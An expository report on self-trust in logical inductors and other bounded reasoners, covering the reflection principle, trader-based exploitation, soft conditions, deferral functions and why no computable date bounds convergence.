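# Asymptotic and finite-time guarantees of self-trust for logical inductors and other bounded reasoners

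## What does it mean for a reasoner to trust its later beliefs?

Self-trust concerns how a reasoner's present beliefs relate to the beliefs it expects to hold later, after more evidence or more thought. The question has an exact answer for an ideal reasoner, but it is much harder for a bounded reasoner, which has limited computing time and so does not know every consequence of what it knows. Every person and every computer program is a bounded reasoner. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes mathematically how such a reasoner could assign probabilities to statements it has not yet had time to prove or refute, and proves that it comes to trust its own future opinions. The theorems describe the reasoner's behavior in the long run and give no general figure for how long that takes.

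Suppose a reasoner must set a price today on a ticket that pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. It has not computed the digit, so ten cents seems fair, even though the digit is a fixed mathematical fact. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, makes the same point with the 10^100th digit, which as far as he knows nobody has the resources to compute. He assigns a probability of about one tenth to each possible value and expects his readers to do the same.

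By tomorrow our reasoner will have calculated the nearer digit, so it will price the ticket at $1 or at nothing. Today's price of ten cents is consistent with that, because it reflects a one-in-ten chance of a dollar. But if the reasoner expected tomorrow's price to average thirty cents, it would be quoting ten cents today for a ticket it expects to value at three times as much.

### The ideal Bayesian

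The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this thought into a general rule in 1984 and called it the reflection principle. Spohn (2023) explains it as a constraint on conditional probabilities: on the supposition that tomorrow's probability for a claim A will be p, today's probability for A should also be p. In symbols,

P_today(A | P_tomorrow(A) = p) = p.

Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* gives the rougher averaged form, in which the present credence in A equals the expected future credence in A. It follows from the first form if one averages over the possible values of p.

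For an ideal Bayesian the principle is a theorem. Such a reasoner has probabilities that obey all the laws of probability, and it changes them only by conditioning: when evidence e arrives, it adopts the probabilities it had already assigned on the supposition of e. Let X be any quantity whose value it does not know. Then

E[X] = E[ E[X | later evidence] ],

where E stands for expected value. Probabilists call this the tower rule. The proof is a matter of bookkeeping. For each possible piece of evidence e, the product P(e) × E[X | e] is the part of the expectation of X that comes from the cases where e occurs, and the parts add up to the whole.

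Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the rule with a detective who wonders whether Miss Scarlet is the murderer. To use invented figures, suppose the detective thinks there is a 25% chance that the laboratory will find her fingerprints, which would raise the credence in her guilt to 0.9, and a 75% chance that it will not, which would lower it to 0.1. Today's credence must then be 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. This equality is exact and holds between any two days, starting from the first day.

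The detective also expects to become more accurate. Inaccuracy here is the squared difference between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The expected inaccuracy of today's credence of 0.30 is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. After the laboratory report, it will be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 whichever result comes back. The drop of 0.12 equals the variance of the future credence. Because variance is never negative, an ideal Bayesian never expects evidence to make it less accurate on this measure.

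The tower rule also limits how likely an ideal Bayesian's credence is to rise far above its current value. Under this rule, the successive credences in A form a nonnegative martingale, a sequence that never falls below zero and whose expected next value always equals its present value. By the maximal inequality for such sequences, the probability of ever reaching a level c is at most the starting value divided by c. Suppose the credence in A starts at 0.05, and let q be the probability that it reaches 0.95 within some fixed number of days. Let X be the credence on the first day it reaches 0.95, or on the last day if it never does. The expected value of X is still 0.05. The cases that reach 0.95 contribute at least 0.95 × q to that expectation and the other cases contribute at least zero, so q is at most 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. This bound is the same for any number of days, so it holds for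 the whole future.

It also makes repeated reversals rare. Once the credence in A has reached 0.95, the credence in not-A is at most 0.05. By the same argument, the chance that the credence in A ever falls back to 0.05 is then at most 5.3%. The chance that it rises from 0.05 to 0.95 and then falls back is therefore at most 0.28%.

All of these probabilities are the reasoner's own, and they presuppose that it will keep conditioning properly. If it foresees that it won't, it should not follow the reflection principle. According to van Fraassen (1995), most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew beforehand that the sirens' song would disorder his judgement. Ulysses should not adopt now the opinions he expects to have when he hears the song. Spohn considers it well known by now that the principle holds only under restrictions.

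One traditional defence of obeying reflection where it applies is a Dutch book argument, which shows that a reasoner who breaks a rule will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Briggs notes that arguments of this kind, with bets spread over time, support both reflection and conditioning. In a simple version, a reasoner quotes 30 cents for a ticket on A but values at 40 cents a contract that will pay whatever its own price for A is tomorrow. A bookie buys the ticket for 30 cents and sells the reasoner the contract for 40. Tomorrow the bookie sells the ticket back at the reasoner's new price and owes the same amount on the contract, so those two payments cancel. The bookie keeps ten cents, whether or not A is true and whatever the new price is.

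### What the ideal case takes for granted

None of this helps with the digit of pi. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, that fact follows from elementary arithmetic, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. An ideal Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues, who use this example, trace recognition of the difficulty back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Yuan puts it more generally: if probabilities are coherent, meaning consistent with one another as the laws require, then every provable statement already has probability 1. The ideal Bayesian therefore prices our ticket at $1 or nothing before any calculation, and it satisfies the tower rule trivially because it has nothing left to learn about the digit.

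The theorem's proof does not carry over to a bounded reasoner, for several reasons. The proof assumes that the parts of an expectation add up to the whole, but a reasoner that has not yet noticed how two sentences are related may assign them prices that do not add up. Its beliefs can also change because a calculation finishes, without any outside evidence, and this is not Bayesian conditioning. Finally, the price it will assign tomorrow is the output of a long computation it has not yet run, so its expectation of that price is a guess about mathematics and can be wrong in the same ways as a guess about pi.

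The Dutch book defence also fails, because it requires the reasoner to know every logical fact. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) adopt the philosopher Ellery Eells's observation that a bookie can exploit a reasoner by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. A bookie who has computed the digit and found a 7 can buy the ticket from the reasoner for ten cents and collect a dollar. By the classical standard, this loss makes the reasoner irrational, even though no one meets that requirement.

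Mathematicians in Hilbert's time looked for formal systems that could prove their own reliability, but work by Gödel, Kleene and Rosser in the 1930s showed that strong forms of self-trust are impossible for formal proof systems. Human mathematicians still usually trust their future reasoning fairly well. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a method of assigning probabilities that could do the same, and they found one by weakening the Dutch book standard enough for a computable reasoner to meet it.

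### Logical inductors

Logical induction models a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. Each sentence φ of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. On each day n, the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence and must buy or sell at that price. The price is also the reasoner's probability for φ, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Each day is a stage of computation, and the reasoner may use more computing time on each day than on the one before.

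Settled facts come from a *deductive process*, a slow theorem prover that outputs sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ contains all theorems with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. The reasoner's task is to assign sensible probabilities to sentences long before the process proves them.

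Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds to value shares in sentences that are still unsettled. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is *plausible* on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the logical connectives, so that "φ and ψ" is true exactly when φ and ψ both are. A plausible world may be impossible, since some plausible worlds make 1 + 1 = 2 false until the deductive process has proved it.

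The bettors are *traders*. A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day, that turn the history of prices up to and including that day into orders to buy and sell. The orders must vary continuously with the prices, because otherwise a trader could exploit any price posted for a sentence such as "this sentence is true if and only if its price today is below 50 cents". The trader would buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, and would profit either way. If the strategy has to pass smoothly from buying to selling, the trader does neither at some price in between. In the discussion under Yuan's essay, Oscar Cunningham explains that a trader may not switch sides of a bet exactly at 60%, but has to shift gradually over some small interval around it.

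Traders must also be *efficiently computable*, meaning that the program that writes the strategy for day n finishes in at most p(n) steps, where p is a fixed polynomial such as n² or 5n³. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because it is mathematically convenient. A stricter limit would give what they call "dumber" inductors that run faster.

A trader's net holdings on day n combine everything it has bought and sold so far with the cash it has paid and received. These holdings have a value in each world that is plausible on that day. The trader wins, or *exploits* the market, if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

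Suppose the reasoner prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 40. On day 39 the trader is down $19.50 in the worst plausible world, the most it ever risks losing. Once the proof appears, it is up 50 cents a share in every plausible world. Its profit is $20 on day 40 and grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so the trader exploits the market.

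A trader can also profit from a market's prices without buying any sentence that the deductive process settles. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, "φ or ψ" is provable although neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, at least one of φ and ψ is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least $10. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

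A sequence of prices is a logical inductor, relative to a given deductive process, if it satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, which requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, and they give an algorithm that they describe as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

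The criterion rules out errors that keep recurring in a pattern a fast program can find. Suppose an inductor forever priced tickets that hard digits of pi are 7s at 30 cents, when only a tenth of those digits were 7s. A trader could keep profiting by selling them. The inductor therefore has to learn the right price, which is ten cents if no efficient method predicts the digits any better. The criterion doesn't guarantee the right price for any single ticket, because a trader who makes a million dollars from the inductor's early mistakes and never profits again has not exploited it.

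### Agreement and accuracy

The word "trust" covers two relations that can come apart. One is agreement between what a reasoner believes now and what it expects to believe later. For a quantity X and a later day m, the difference

Eₙ[X] − Eₙ[ Eₘ[X] ]

is the *self-trust gap* on day n: the present expectation of X, minus the present expectation of the later expectation of X. For an ideal Bayesian it is zero every day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for a logical inductor it shrinks towards zero, for suitable sequences of quantities and later days.

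A reasoner can have a self-trust gap of zero without ever learning anything, for example if it prices every sentence at 50 cents forever and knows that it will. It can also have a large gap even though its later beliefs will be correct. This happens if it will learn a digit tomorrow from a working calculator but is convinced today that the calculator is broken and tends to report 7s, because it then expects its later belief to be misled.

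*Warranted trust* is trust in later beliefs that are in fact accurate. The detective's expected inaccuracy falls from 0.21 to 0.09, but this does not show that its trust is warranted, because the detective calculated both figures from its own probabilities. If the laboratory is corrupt and the detective does not suspect this, the figures stay the same, but the later credence may be less accurate than the earlier one.

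An ideal Bayesian's beliefs agree exactly with its expected later beliefs from the first day, but the familiar defence of subjective probability guarantees accuracy only in the limit. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) summarises that defence: under a variety of sufficient conditions, any opinion that is not extreme to begin with will almost surely converge to certainty about the truth as shared evidence accumulates. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the possible histories of evidence, so convergence can still fail in some histories.

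### Limits, dates and mistake bounds

Suppose a reasoner assigns a probability to one new theorem each day, and we count a miss whenever that probability is below 90%. We could offer someone who wants to rely on the reasoner any of three guarantees.

A *limit* guarantees that the misses eventually stop, both for this threshold and for every stricter one, such as 99 cents or 99.9. Garrabrant and colleagues define learning "in a timely manner" this way. For every margin of error, there must be a day after which the price stays within that margin of the right value. They point out that their definition doesn't limit how late that day can be. It would therefore allow a million misses in the first million days.

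A *convergence date* is a day after which the reasoner is guaranteed not to miss. If that date is day 1,000, anyone who consults the reasoner on day 1,001 can rely on its price.

A *mistake bound* limits how many misses there can be, but not when they happen. A guarantee of at most three misses permits far fewer than a guarantee of none after day 1,000, which allows a thousand, but the three may fall on days 1, 2 and 3, or on day 5, day 40,000 and day 10^100. If only two misses have been recorded by day 1,001, nobody can rule out a third that day. Once someone has recognised all three, the bound guarantees that there will be no more. That may take a long time, because a low price on a hard theorem can be recognised as a miss only once the theorem is proved.

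Which of these guarantees is useful depends on the decision. The mistake bound suits someone who will act on a thousand of the reasoner's prices, with equal and modest stakes each time, since at most 0.3% of the prices can be misses. Someone with a single irreversible decision to make on day 1,001 needs a date by which the misses have stopped. Such a date always implies a mistake bound, and mistake bounds at every threshold together imply a limit. Neither converse holds, because a limit doesn't bound the number of misses and a mistake bound doesn't determine when they stop.

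An ideal Bayesian's self-trust is guaranteed from day one. The maximal inequality for its beliefs is closer to a mistake bound, since it makes large reversals improbable without indicating when one might occur. Garrabrant and colleagues write that the properties of their algorithm hold either asymptotically, "with poor convergence bounds", or in the limit.

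## For which questions and conditions does the guarantee hold?

The self-trust gap of a logical inductor tends to zero only for certain questions and certain later days. In the theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues, a program supplies one sentence φₙ for each day n, and a rule f names a later day f(n). Roughly, by a companion theorem on conditional probabilities, the inductor on day n gives φₙ a probability of at least about p, given that the price of φₙ on day f(n) will exceed p. Both results have restrictions, and simple counterexamples show why most of them are needed.

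### Conditions that switch on gradually

A sharp condition, such as "the later price is above 0.5", either holds or doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues use a *soft condition* instead, which switches on gradually as the price crosses the threshold. They choose a small width δ and define

Ind_δ(x > y) = 0 if x ≤ y,

Ind_δ(x > y) = (x − y)/δ if y < x ≤ y + δ,

Ind_δ(x > y) = 1 if x > y + δ.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a width of 0.01, a later price of 0.503 counts as 0.3 of a case, a price of 0.52 counts as a full case, and a price of exactly 0.5 doesn't count.

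Let q be the price of φₙ on day f(n), and let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The companion theorem is then

Eₙ[ 1(φₙ) × Ind_δ(q > p) ] ≳ p × Eₙ[ Ind_δ(q > p) ],

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left tends to zero as n grows. Dividing both sides by the expectation on the right gives the rough version, but the division also magnifies the shortfall. Suppose p is 0.95 and the shortfall is 0.01. If the condition has a present expectation of 0.5, the probability of φₙ on that condition is at least 0.95 − 0.01/0.5 = 0.93. If its expectation is only 0.01, the bound is 0.95 − 1, which rules nothing out. The theorem therefore has little to offer about later prices that the inductor now considers very unlikely.

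A sentence about its own later price shows why the condition has to be soft. For every n, Gödel's diagonal lemma, which builds self-referring sentences in arithmetic, supplies a sentence φₙ meaning "my price on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, φₙ is false, so anyone who supposes this in advance should give φₙ a probability of zero. A sharp form of self-trust would instead require at least 0.5. A logical inductor does not satisfy the sharp form, because arithmetic refutes the conjunction of φₙ with "the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at least 0.5", and the price of that conjunction therefore tends to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that the sharp form would be undesirable as well as false.

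The soft form still holds because of where the prices of such sentences settle. A simpler example is the sentence "my price today is below 0.8". Traders buy it if its price is clearly below 0.8 and sell it if the price is clearly above. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, in what they call the paradox resistance theorem, that the price of the nth such sentence on day n tends to 0.8, and the same holds for any other threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Eventually the price is so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. The proportion of these sentences that are true keeps returning to values near 80%, though it need not stay there.

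They compare this to a person whose friend owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, the person will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If the person becomes confident that the claim is true, that is a reason to doubt it, because a probability of 80% or more at ten would make it false. Confidence that it is false is likewise a reason to believe it, so the person's probability ends up hovering around 80%.

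For the sentence about day f(n), the product 1(φₙ) × Ind_δ(q > 0.5) is always zero, since φₙ is false whenever q exceeds 0.5. The theorem can therefore hold only if the right-hand side also tends to zero, and it does, because the inductor comes to expect that q will exceed 0.5 by much less than δ, if at all. If the threshold is 0.48 instead, the condition is almost sure to be fully met, and the inductor gives φₙ a probability of about 0.5, which satisfies the theorem. For an ordinary question, the sharp and soft conditions differ only if the later price exceeds the threshold by less than δ.

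### Questions that a fast program can write down

The sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … must form an efficiently computable sequence. This limits the time needed to write down φₙ, but not the time needed to find out whether it is true.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In its usual form, Ack(1,1), Ack(2,2) and Ack(3,3) are 3, 7 and 61, and Ack(4,4) has too many digits to write out. Let φₙ be "the Ack(n,n)th digit of pi is a 7". A program can produce this sentence by inserting n into a template, without evaluating the function. The deductive process eventually settles each sentence, but for large n it does so long after day n.

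For these sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues assume that no fast method can pick out days on which 7s are unusually common or rare. Such a method gives each day a weight between 0 and 1, and the total weight grows without limit. A fast program must write the formula for each day's weight, although the formula may depend continuously on the prices so far. Under every such method, the weighted share of 7s must tend to one tenth. Given this assumption, they prove that the price of φₙ on day n tends to 0.1. Any lasting error would let a trader profit, as with the digits priced at 30 cents, and the trader can limit its risk by never holding more than one unsettled share at a time.

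The inductor's expectation of its later price is also about 0.1, even if by then the deductive process has settled the digit and the price has moved close to 0 or 1. The self-trust gap therefore goes to zero for questions that the inductor cannot answer on the earlier day.

### Days that a slow program selects

The guarantee looks weaker when someone else decides which prices matter. In an example worked out here from the theorems above, an examiner has a slow program that computes these digits of pi. The examiner consults the inductor on day n only if digit number Ack(n,n) is a 7. On each of those days, the inductor quotes about ten cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar, so its error stays at about ninety cents.

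No efficiently computable trader can exploit this error. Over 10,000 days, about 1,000 of the digits will be 7s. A trader who buys a ticket every day pays about $1,000 and collects about $1,000. One who buys only on the examiner's days pays about $100 and still collects about $1,000. But that trader would have to work out on day n, within a polynomial number of steps, whether the digit is a 7, and the assumption about the digits rules this out. Waiting for the slow program to finish doesn't help either, because by then other traders have also had time to run it and the price is already close to a dollar.

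The self-trust gap tends to zero over all days, so it also tends to zero over the examiner's days. The inductor's forecasts on those days are still inaccurate. On each one, it expects its later price to average ten cents, but the price rises to about a dollar.

The guarantee also depends on how the question is worded. Let s(k) be the kth day on which the examiner calls. A fast program can write "digit number Ack(s(k), s(k)) of pi is a 7" by copying out the definition of s, without computing the day. Every sentence in this sequence is provable, so the price of the kth sentence on day k tends to 1. The examiner instead writes the day as an explicit number, which requires running the slow program. The inductor can price the first sentence near 1 and the second at 0.10, because it hasn't yet established that they concern the same digit.

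### A question asked once

Garrabrant and colleagues can say only that an inductor's price for a single sentence converges to 1 if the sentence is provable, to 0 if its negation is provable, and to something strictly in between if neither is. This doesn't constrain the price on any particular day. They consider whether an inductor will have accurate beliefs on day n about its own price for a particular sentence, and answer that "it's hard to say", because that depends on what the inductor has learned by then.

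"Logical Induction" also proves that a logical inductor remains one if somebody changes its prices on finitely many days. In the paper's example, somebody ruins the inductor's beliefs on day 23 by setting every price to 0. A small variation, worked out for this report, produces the largest possible self-trust gap. The paper defines the inductor's expectation of a quantity on day 23 as the average price of 23 sentences, which state that the quantity exceeds 0, 1/23, 2/23 and so on up to 22/23. Suppose somebody sets the price of φ on day 23 to 0, and sets the price of all 23 sentences about φ's price on day 24 to 1. The inductor then gives φ probability 0 on day 23 but expects to give it probability 1 the next day. It still satisfies the logical induction criterion, because only one day's prices were changed.

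One can usually place a question in an informative sequence of related questions. For example, "Program prg outputs 17 on input 32" belongs to one sequence in which the input varies and another in which the output varies. The theorems guarantee that prices along each sequence eventually become reasonable, but they don't establish whether the question of interest comes before or after that point. Asking the same question every day also gives an efficiently computable sequence, so the self-trust gap for that question tends to zero, but the theorems don't bound the gap on any given day.

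In practice, a reasoner's questions come from customers, opponents and accidents, and there may be no fast program that can predict them. We can't tell whether the theorems apply by examining the questions so far, because any finite list is the beginning of some efficiently computable sequence: a program can store the list in a table and continue with anything. The prices on any finite list can also be as bad as they were on day 23.

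A fast program may at least be able to list the questions the environment could ask. Suppose it lists ten each day, and the environment then picks one by any method. The questions in each position on the list form an efficiently computable sequence, and the self-trust gap tends to zero in each of these ten sequences. The largest of the ten gaps therefore tends to zero too, so present prices agree with expected later prices in the limit, whichever questions the environment picks. The prices may still be inaccurate, because an environment like the examiner can pick the questions that the inductor gets wrong.

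A reasoner can defend itself against such an examiner by treating the question as evidence. "The examiner asks on day n" is provably equivalent to "digit number Ack(n,n) is a 7", and a fast program can write both sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that inductors come to respect logical relationships of this kind, so the prices of the two sentences and of their conjunction all tend to 0.1. The probability of a 7, given that the examiner asks, is the price of the conjunction divided by the price of "the examiner asks", so it tends to 0.1/0.1 = 1, which is the right answer. This calculation works only if someone can state the examiner's rule. If nobody can, the reasoner would have to learn the connection from its record of past questions.

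### How far ahead the later day may lie

The rule f that gives the later day must be a *deferral function*, meaning that f(n) is always later than n and that some algorithm computes f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). The rules "tomorrow", "day 2ⁿ" and "day Ack(n,n)" all qualify. Very distant days are easy to specify because the time allowed grows with the date. The definition excludes rules that give days that arrive soon but take a long time to compute.

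Another example, worked out for this report, shows how allowing such days would break the guarantee. Let L(n) be a day by which a fixed program has finished computing digit number Ack(n,n), so that the price of "this digit is a 7" is close to 0 or 1. Let f(n) be L(n) if the digit is a 7, and tomorrow if it isn't. In a tenth of cases the later price is about 1, and in the rest it is still about 0.1, so the average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The inductor can learn this average, but its price today is 0.10, so the self-trust gap stays near −0.09 forever. The gap arises because f uses the digit's value to choose the day on which the price is read. It is not a deferral function, because on nine days out of ten f(n) is tomorrow, and no fast calculation can confirm this by then.

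A deferral function can grow arbitrarily fast, but its values are always finite days. The guarantee therefore does not cover the limit of the prices, P∞(φ), which need not be computable. In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) asked whether some inductor over Peano arithmetic could also trust its limiting prices. This would require Peano arithmetic to prove that P∞(φ) exists and lies between 0 and 1, and the inductor's expectation of P∞(φ) to approach its current price for φ.

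He described an attempt that meets the first requirement and fails the second. It adds a rule to the usual algorithm that sets all prices to zero forever if the deductive process ever contradicts itself. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so this never happens, but the rule allows Peano arithmetic to prove that the limit exists. If the axioms are consistent, the usual convergence proof applies, and if they are not, the limit is zero. The price of a trivially true sentence tends to 1, but Peano arithmetic can prove only that the limiting price is 1 if the axioms are consistent and 0 otherwise. The inductor's expectation of the limiting price therefore tends to its limiting probability that the axioms are consistent. That probability is below 1, and so below the sentence's limiting price, because Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and the limiting price of an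 unprovable sentence is always below 1.

The inductor's doubt about consistency is limited to proofs of unlimited length. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any computable function g, an inductor over a consistent theory becomes confident, by day n, that no contradiction has a proof of g(n) symbols or fewer.

A commenter under Garrabrant's post proposed a different repair, in which a deductive process that contradicted itself would continue by adding sentences consistent with its earlier output. Peano arithmetic could then prove that the prices converge whether or not a contradiction occurred. The commenter later marked a key paragraph of the proof as false and wrote that the construction seemed to be broken, so the exchange leaves the question open. The commenter also sketched an argument that assuming the axioms are consistent does not change, in the limit, the price the inductor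 expects on any deferral day. If that argument is right, the difficulty arises only at the infinite horizon.

### Slower and faster traders

Every ordinary logical inductor contains an exponential-time inductor, which is a sequence of prices that no trader with exponential running time can exploit. If we keep only the prices from days 2^(2ⁿ) for n = 1, 2, 3, … (days 4, 16, 256 and so on) and thin out the deductive process in the same way, the remaining prices form an exponential-time inductor.

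The proof turns a slow trader into a fast one. Suppose a trader exploits the thinned-out prices and needs at most c × 2^(n^c) steps to write its nth strategy, for some constant c. A second trader can copy that strategy on day N = 2^(2ⁿ) of the original sequence and do nothing on the days in between. Since 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, the copying takes fewer than N steps once n is large. The second trader therefore runs in polynomial time and exploits the original inductor, which is impossible. This argument needs the double exponent. If the second trader copied the nth strategy on day 2ⁿ instead, it would have at most about 2^(kn) steps for some fixed k, which is eventually too few for a strategy that takes 2^(n²) steps.

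The choice of trader class thus partly determines the days on which questions can be answered. The guarantee can cover questions that take exponential time to write down if the reasoner answers the nth of them on day 2^(2ⁿ), which puts the fifth on about day 4.3 billion. The converse fails, because the prices on days 2^(2ⁿ) can form an exponential-time inductor while the prices on the other days never converge. However, an inductor that resists a larger class of traders also resists any smaller class within it.

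No computable sequence of prices can resist every computable trader, however long the reasoner runs each day. A short argument worked out for this report uses the sentence "my price today is below 0.5", with one such sentence for each day. A trader with enough time can run the reasoner's program and learn today's price before trading. It then buys a share if the price is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise, gaining at least fifty cents once the deductive process settles the sentence. If it waits for each trade to settle before making the next, it never risks more than a dollar, and its profits grow without limit. The requirement that orders vary continuously with prices doesn't stop this trader, because it places a fixed order that it has calculated in advance. A logical inductor avoids this exploitation only because polynomial-time traders cannot calculate its prices in time, so its running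 time must grow faster than any polynomial.

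## Can the reasoner compute when its trust becomes reliable?

For any logical inductor and any suitable sequence of questions, there is a date after which the self-trust gap stays below 0.01. The reasoner can rely on this date only if it can find out what it is. It can compute today's gap exactly, but it has no general method for computing the date, and the logical induction criterion alone implies nothing about any particular day.

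### What the criterion implies about a single day

The example of the ruined prices on day 23 relies on a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call closure under finite perturbations. If two price sequences differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is.

The proof copies a trader from one market to the other. Suppose markets A and B have the same prices from day 1,000 onward, and an efficiently computable trader exploits A. Its strategy may refer to early prices, for example by buying more shares the further a price has risen since day 12. The price on day 12 may be different in market B, so for the first 999 days the copy uses a stored table of A's prices instead of B's. The table is finite because each day's price list has only finitely many nonzero entries, so the copy still runs in polynomial time. It places the same orders as the original every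 day.

Before day 1,000, the copy may pay prices for those orders that differ from the original's by up to a dollar a share. If the original trades at most one share a day, the two traders' holdings differ in value by at most $999 in any world, and this difference stops changing after day 999. It can't make unlimited gains limited or limited losses unlimited, so the copy exploits B. The same argument works in the other direction.

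There is no day after which the gap between today's price and the expected price tomorrow is smaller than 0.5 in every logical inductor. Day 10^100, for example, is not late enough. We can take any inductor and make the same change on day 10^100 + 1 that produced a gap of size 1 on day 23, and the result is still a logical inductor. The same argument works against any other date, and against any other claim about the prices on a particular day.

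Garrabrant and colleagues accept this consequence. They say that an inductor may occasionally become certain of something without justification, for example that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, but that it always corrects such errors. They can't say by when without further facts about the particular algorithm that produces the prices.

### Sentences that no trader has considered

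The standard algorithm, which Garrabrant and colleagues use to prove that logical inductors exist, can produce a large gap because it prices some sentences at zero by default. On day n, it gives each of the first n traders on an infinite list a budget and combines them into a single trader. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader's orders for that day can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Any sentence for which the combined trader could not place an order gets a price of zero, whether it is true or false.

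An example worked out for this report shows the effect on self-trust. Suppose φ has a price of 0.9 on day n. The inductor's expectation of φ's later price is the average price of n sentences about that later price. If none of the active traders deals in any of these sentences, they all have a price of zero, so the expected later price is zero and the self-trust gap is 0.9. The zeros reflect only the lack of trading, but read literally they mean the inductor is certain that φ's price will have fallen to zero by the later day.

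This can last as long as we like, because Garrabrant and colleagues don't fix the order of the list. They require only that every efficiently computable trader appears on it at least once. In another example worked out here, the first million entries are copies of one simple trader. When φ's price is p, this trader orders 0.9 − p shares of φ, selling if that number is negative, so it places no order only when the price is 0.9. By day 20, the algorithm must bring φ's price within a thousandth of 0.9 to keep the combined trader's gains below 2⁻²⁰ dollars. No other sentence has a price above zero until day 1,000,001, so the gap stays at about 0.9 for nearly the whole million days, even if the deductive process refuted φ on day 1. The algorithm is still a correct version of the standard one, and its self-trust gap still tends to zero.

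The zero default is a feature of this algorithm that the criterion doesn't require. The post *universal inductors* describes a variant with a full probability distribution over infinite bit strings on every day, and *what are universal inductors again* gives a construction for it that assigns probability one half to statements too large for the traders to have dealt with yet. If the n sentences about φ's later price were all of that kind, their average probability would be 0.5 and the gap for φ would be 0.4. For a sentence with a price of 0.5, the gap would be zero, even though the reasoner would know no more about its later price than before.

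### Why theorems have no computable date

The only result Garrabrant and colleagues prove in their discussion of convergence rates is negative. It concerns how long the prices of theorems take to approach 1, and it applies to any logical inductor over a theory that can describe every computable function, such as Peano arithmetic.

Let f be a function that takes a sentence φ and a margin ε and returns a day. Suppose that whenever φ is provable, Pₙ(φ) > 1 − ε on every day n after f(φ, ε). If φ isn't provable, f may return any day. By the proposition, no program computes such a function.

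Knowing the date would let us use a low price as evidence about what is provable. Suppose f returned day 5,000 for Goldbach's conjecture and a margin of 0.01. If the price on day 5,001 were 0.98, we would know that the conjecture had no proof. A price of 0.995 would not settle whether it has a proof, since an unprovable sentence can have a price that high, so we would have to try a smaller margin.

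The full proof assumes that a program does compute f, and runs two searches side by side for any given sentence φ:

- The first search goes through all possible proofs and stops if it finds a proof of φ.
- The second goes through all pairs of positive whole numbers b and n, and stops if n > f(φ, 1/b) and Pₙ(φ) ≤ 1 − 1/b.

A program can carry out both searches, because f and the prices are computable.

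Suppose first that φ is provable. Then the search for a proof eventually succeeds. The search for a low price never does because, by the definition of f, a provable sentence has no low price after the stated day.

If instead φ is not provable, the search for a proof runs forever, but the price of φ tends to a limit below 1. For large enough b, 1 − 1/b lies above that limit, so the price eventually stays below 1 − 1/b. This includes days after f(φ, 1/b), so the search for a low price succeeds. In either case exactly one search stops, and we learn whether φ is provable. No program can decide this for every sentence of such a theory, so no program computes f.

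The argument in the unprovable case depends on the price of φ staying bounded away from 1, a property Garrabrant and colleagues call *non-dogmatism*. Without it, the price of an unprovable sentence could climb toward 1 quickly enough to stay above 1 − 1/b on every day after f(φ, 1/b), and both searches would run forever.

A trader with a small budget enforces the property. It sells one share of φ when the price rises above 1/2, another when it rises above 3/4, another above 7/8, and so on. If φ is true, the trader loses at most 50 cents on the first share, 25 cents on the second and 12.5 cents on the third, so its total loss never exceeds a dollar. If φ is false, it keeps the full sale price, which is more than 50 cents a share. Since φ is unprovable, a world in which it is false remains plausible on every day. If the price tended to 1, the trader would therefore keep selling, and its possible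 gains would grow without limit.

The proposition also rules out a program that always overestimates the date, by a short argument worked out here. If a date is valid, every later date is valid too, so such a program would itself compute a valid f. So for any computable rule, such as "wait Ack(k,k) days, where k is the number of symbols in φ plus 1/ε", there is some theorem and some margin for which the price is still too low on a day after the wait is over.

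Much simpler reasoners than logical inductors also have this difficulty. One example assigns probability 0.5 to every sentence until the deductive process proves or refutes it, and then assigns 1 or 0. The same two searches show that its dates are uncomputable. This happens because no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof.

### What the proposition leaves open

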